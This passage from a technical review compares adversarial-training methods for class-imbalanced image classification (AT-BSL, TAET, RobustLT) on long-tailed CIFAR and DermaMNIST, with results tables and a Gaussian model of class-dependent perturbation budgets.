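At a ratio of 10, they report accuracy over all ten classes and on each of the five smallest. From these one can calculate the average for the five largest. The robust accuracies are for 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255:

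| Method | Standard, five largest | Standard, five smallest | Robust, five largest | Robust, five smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.9% | 59.1% | 35.6% | 15.7% |
| AT-BSL | 76.1% | 69.4% | 31.2% | 22.5% |
| TAET | 76.3% | 73.0% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

AT-BSL gains accuracy on the small classes and loses some on the large ones, as expected from moving a boundary. TAET makes both groups more robust than plain adversarial training does, so it must improve something besides the balance between classes.

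Much of this improvement may come from avoiding robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues tested every method after the last epoch, which puts AT-BSL at a disadvantage. *Taming the Long Tail* tested both methods on a larger network at an imbalance ratio of 50 and gave AT-BSL its usual augmentation. In that test, AT-BSL had 34.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and TAET had 27.9%.

Wang and colleagues also used DermaMNIST, which has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes and a natural imbalance ratio of about 59. TRADES had a balanced accuracy of 18.9%, barely above the 14.3% from always predicting the same class, while AT-BSL reached 48.6% and TAET 48.4%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.5% with TRADES, 21.0% with AT-BSL and 21.7% with TAET.

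### Class-dependent budgets

*Taming the Long Tail* proposes RobustLT, which gives the attacker a larger perturbation budget for rare classes during training. This forces the network to move the decision boundary further from those classes.

For two Gaussian classes on a line, with variance 1 and an imbalance ratio K, the boundary lies halfway between the original means when

(|μ| - ε₁)² - (|μ| - ε₂)² = 2 ln K

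where ε₁ is the majority's budget and ε₂ the minority's. With |μ| = 3, an 80:20 split and ε₁ = 0.5, the minority's budget has to be 1.14. The equation has a solution with both budgets below |μ| only if |μ| - ε₁ is larger than √(2 ln K), or 1.67 for an 80:20 split. With |μ| = 1, no such pair of budgets works, and the threshold on t can't get below about 0.67. Balanced softmax has no such limit in the Gaussian model.

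For many classes, RobustLT uses the budget

ε_y = ε × [ 1 - α + α √(ln K_y) / A ]

where K_y is the size of the largest class divided by that of class y, and A is the average of √(ln K) over the training examples. The average budget stays at ε. With α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50, the budget ranges from 4/255 for airplanes to about 16/255 for trucks. RobustLT also increases the budgets gradually from zero during the first part of training, so that the attacked images change less from one step to the next.

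It works as an addition to other methods. These are results on the same benchmark with WRN-28-10, a larger network than ResNet-18, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Base method | Standard accuracy, alone | Standard accuracy, with RobustLT | Robust accuracy, alone | Robust accuracy, with RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 58.3% | 61.6% | 26.2% | 27.5% |
| RoBal | 72.7% | 74.6% | 28.9% | 31.0% |
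| AT-BSL with augmentation | 77.1% | 77.6% | 34.6% | 37.5% |

Both accuracies rise in each case, but unequal budgets alone recover much less than balanced softmax does. DAFA was designed for balanced data in which some classes are harder than others, yet it raised the standard accuracy of plain adversarial training to 61.8%, as much as RobustLT did. The gain may therefore partly reflect class difficulty rather than class size.

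### When both accuracies improve

Rebalancing can raise both standard and robust accuracy on a balanced test set because plain adversarial training optimises for the imbalanced class mix of the training set. In the 80:20 Gaussian example, moving the threshold from the robust optimum of 1.39 to 0 likewise raises balanced accuracy from 67% to 84% on unchanged inputs and from 58% to 69% under attack.

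Rebalancing of this kind mostly transfers accuracy from large classes to small ones, so the benefit can disappear when classes are weighted by their original sizes. With that weighting, AT-BSL's gains on the five smallest classes in the *TAET* experiment would add about 2.1 points to standard accuracy, and its losses on the five largest would subtract about 2.2 points if they were spread evenly among those classes. Under attack, the large classes lost more and the small ones gained less, so overall robust accuracy probably fell.

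After rebalancing, the usual tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy returns. At an imbalance ratio of 100, TAET has 4.7 points more robust accuracy than AT-BSL but 2.1 points less standard accuracy. If RobustLT increases its budgets gradually over too much of training, standard accuracy rises and robustness falls. Augmentation and self-distillation can still improve both, because they help the network learn more from the same images.

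Much of the accuracy lost to imbalance is still not recovered. With all 50,000 balanced CIFAR-10 images, Pang and colleagues' TRADES baseline for ResNet-18 had 81.5% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy. Relative to that baseline, self-distillation at an imbalance ratio of 50 recovers over 60% of the standard accuracy that plain adversarial training loses on the long-tailed set, but only about 30% of the robust accuracy. These shares are rough because the training methods differ, but the pattern is consistent with robust accuracy requiring more training examples than standard accuracy.

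Rebalancing also recovers less as the rare classes get smaller. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 5, the ten smallest classes have at least 100 training images each, and self-distillation correctly classifies 44.0% of their test images without an attack and 20.9% under PGD. At a ratio of 50, the ten smallest have 10 to 14 training images each, and these accuracies fall to 14.8% and 5.2%, only slightly above AT-BSL's 10.3% and 4.2%.
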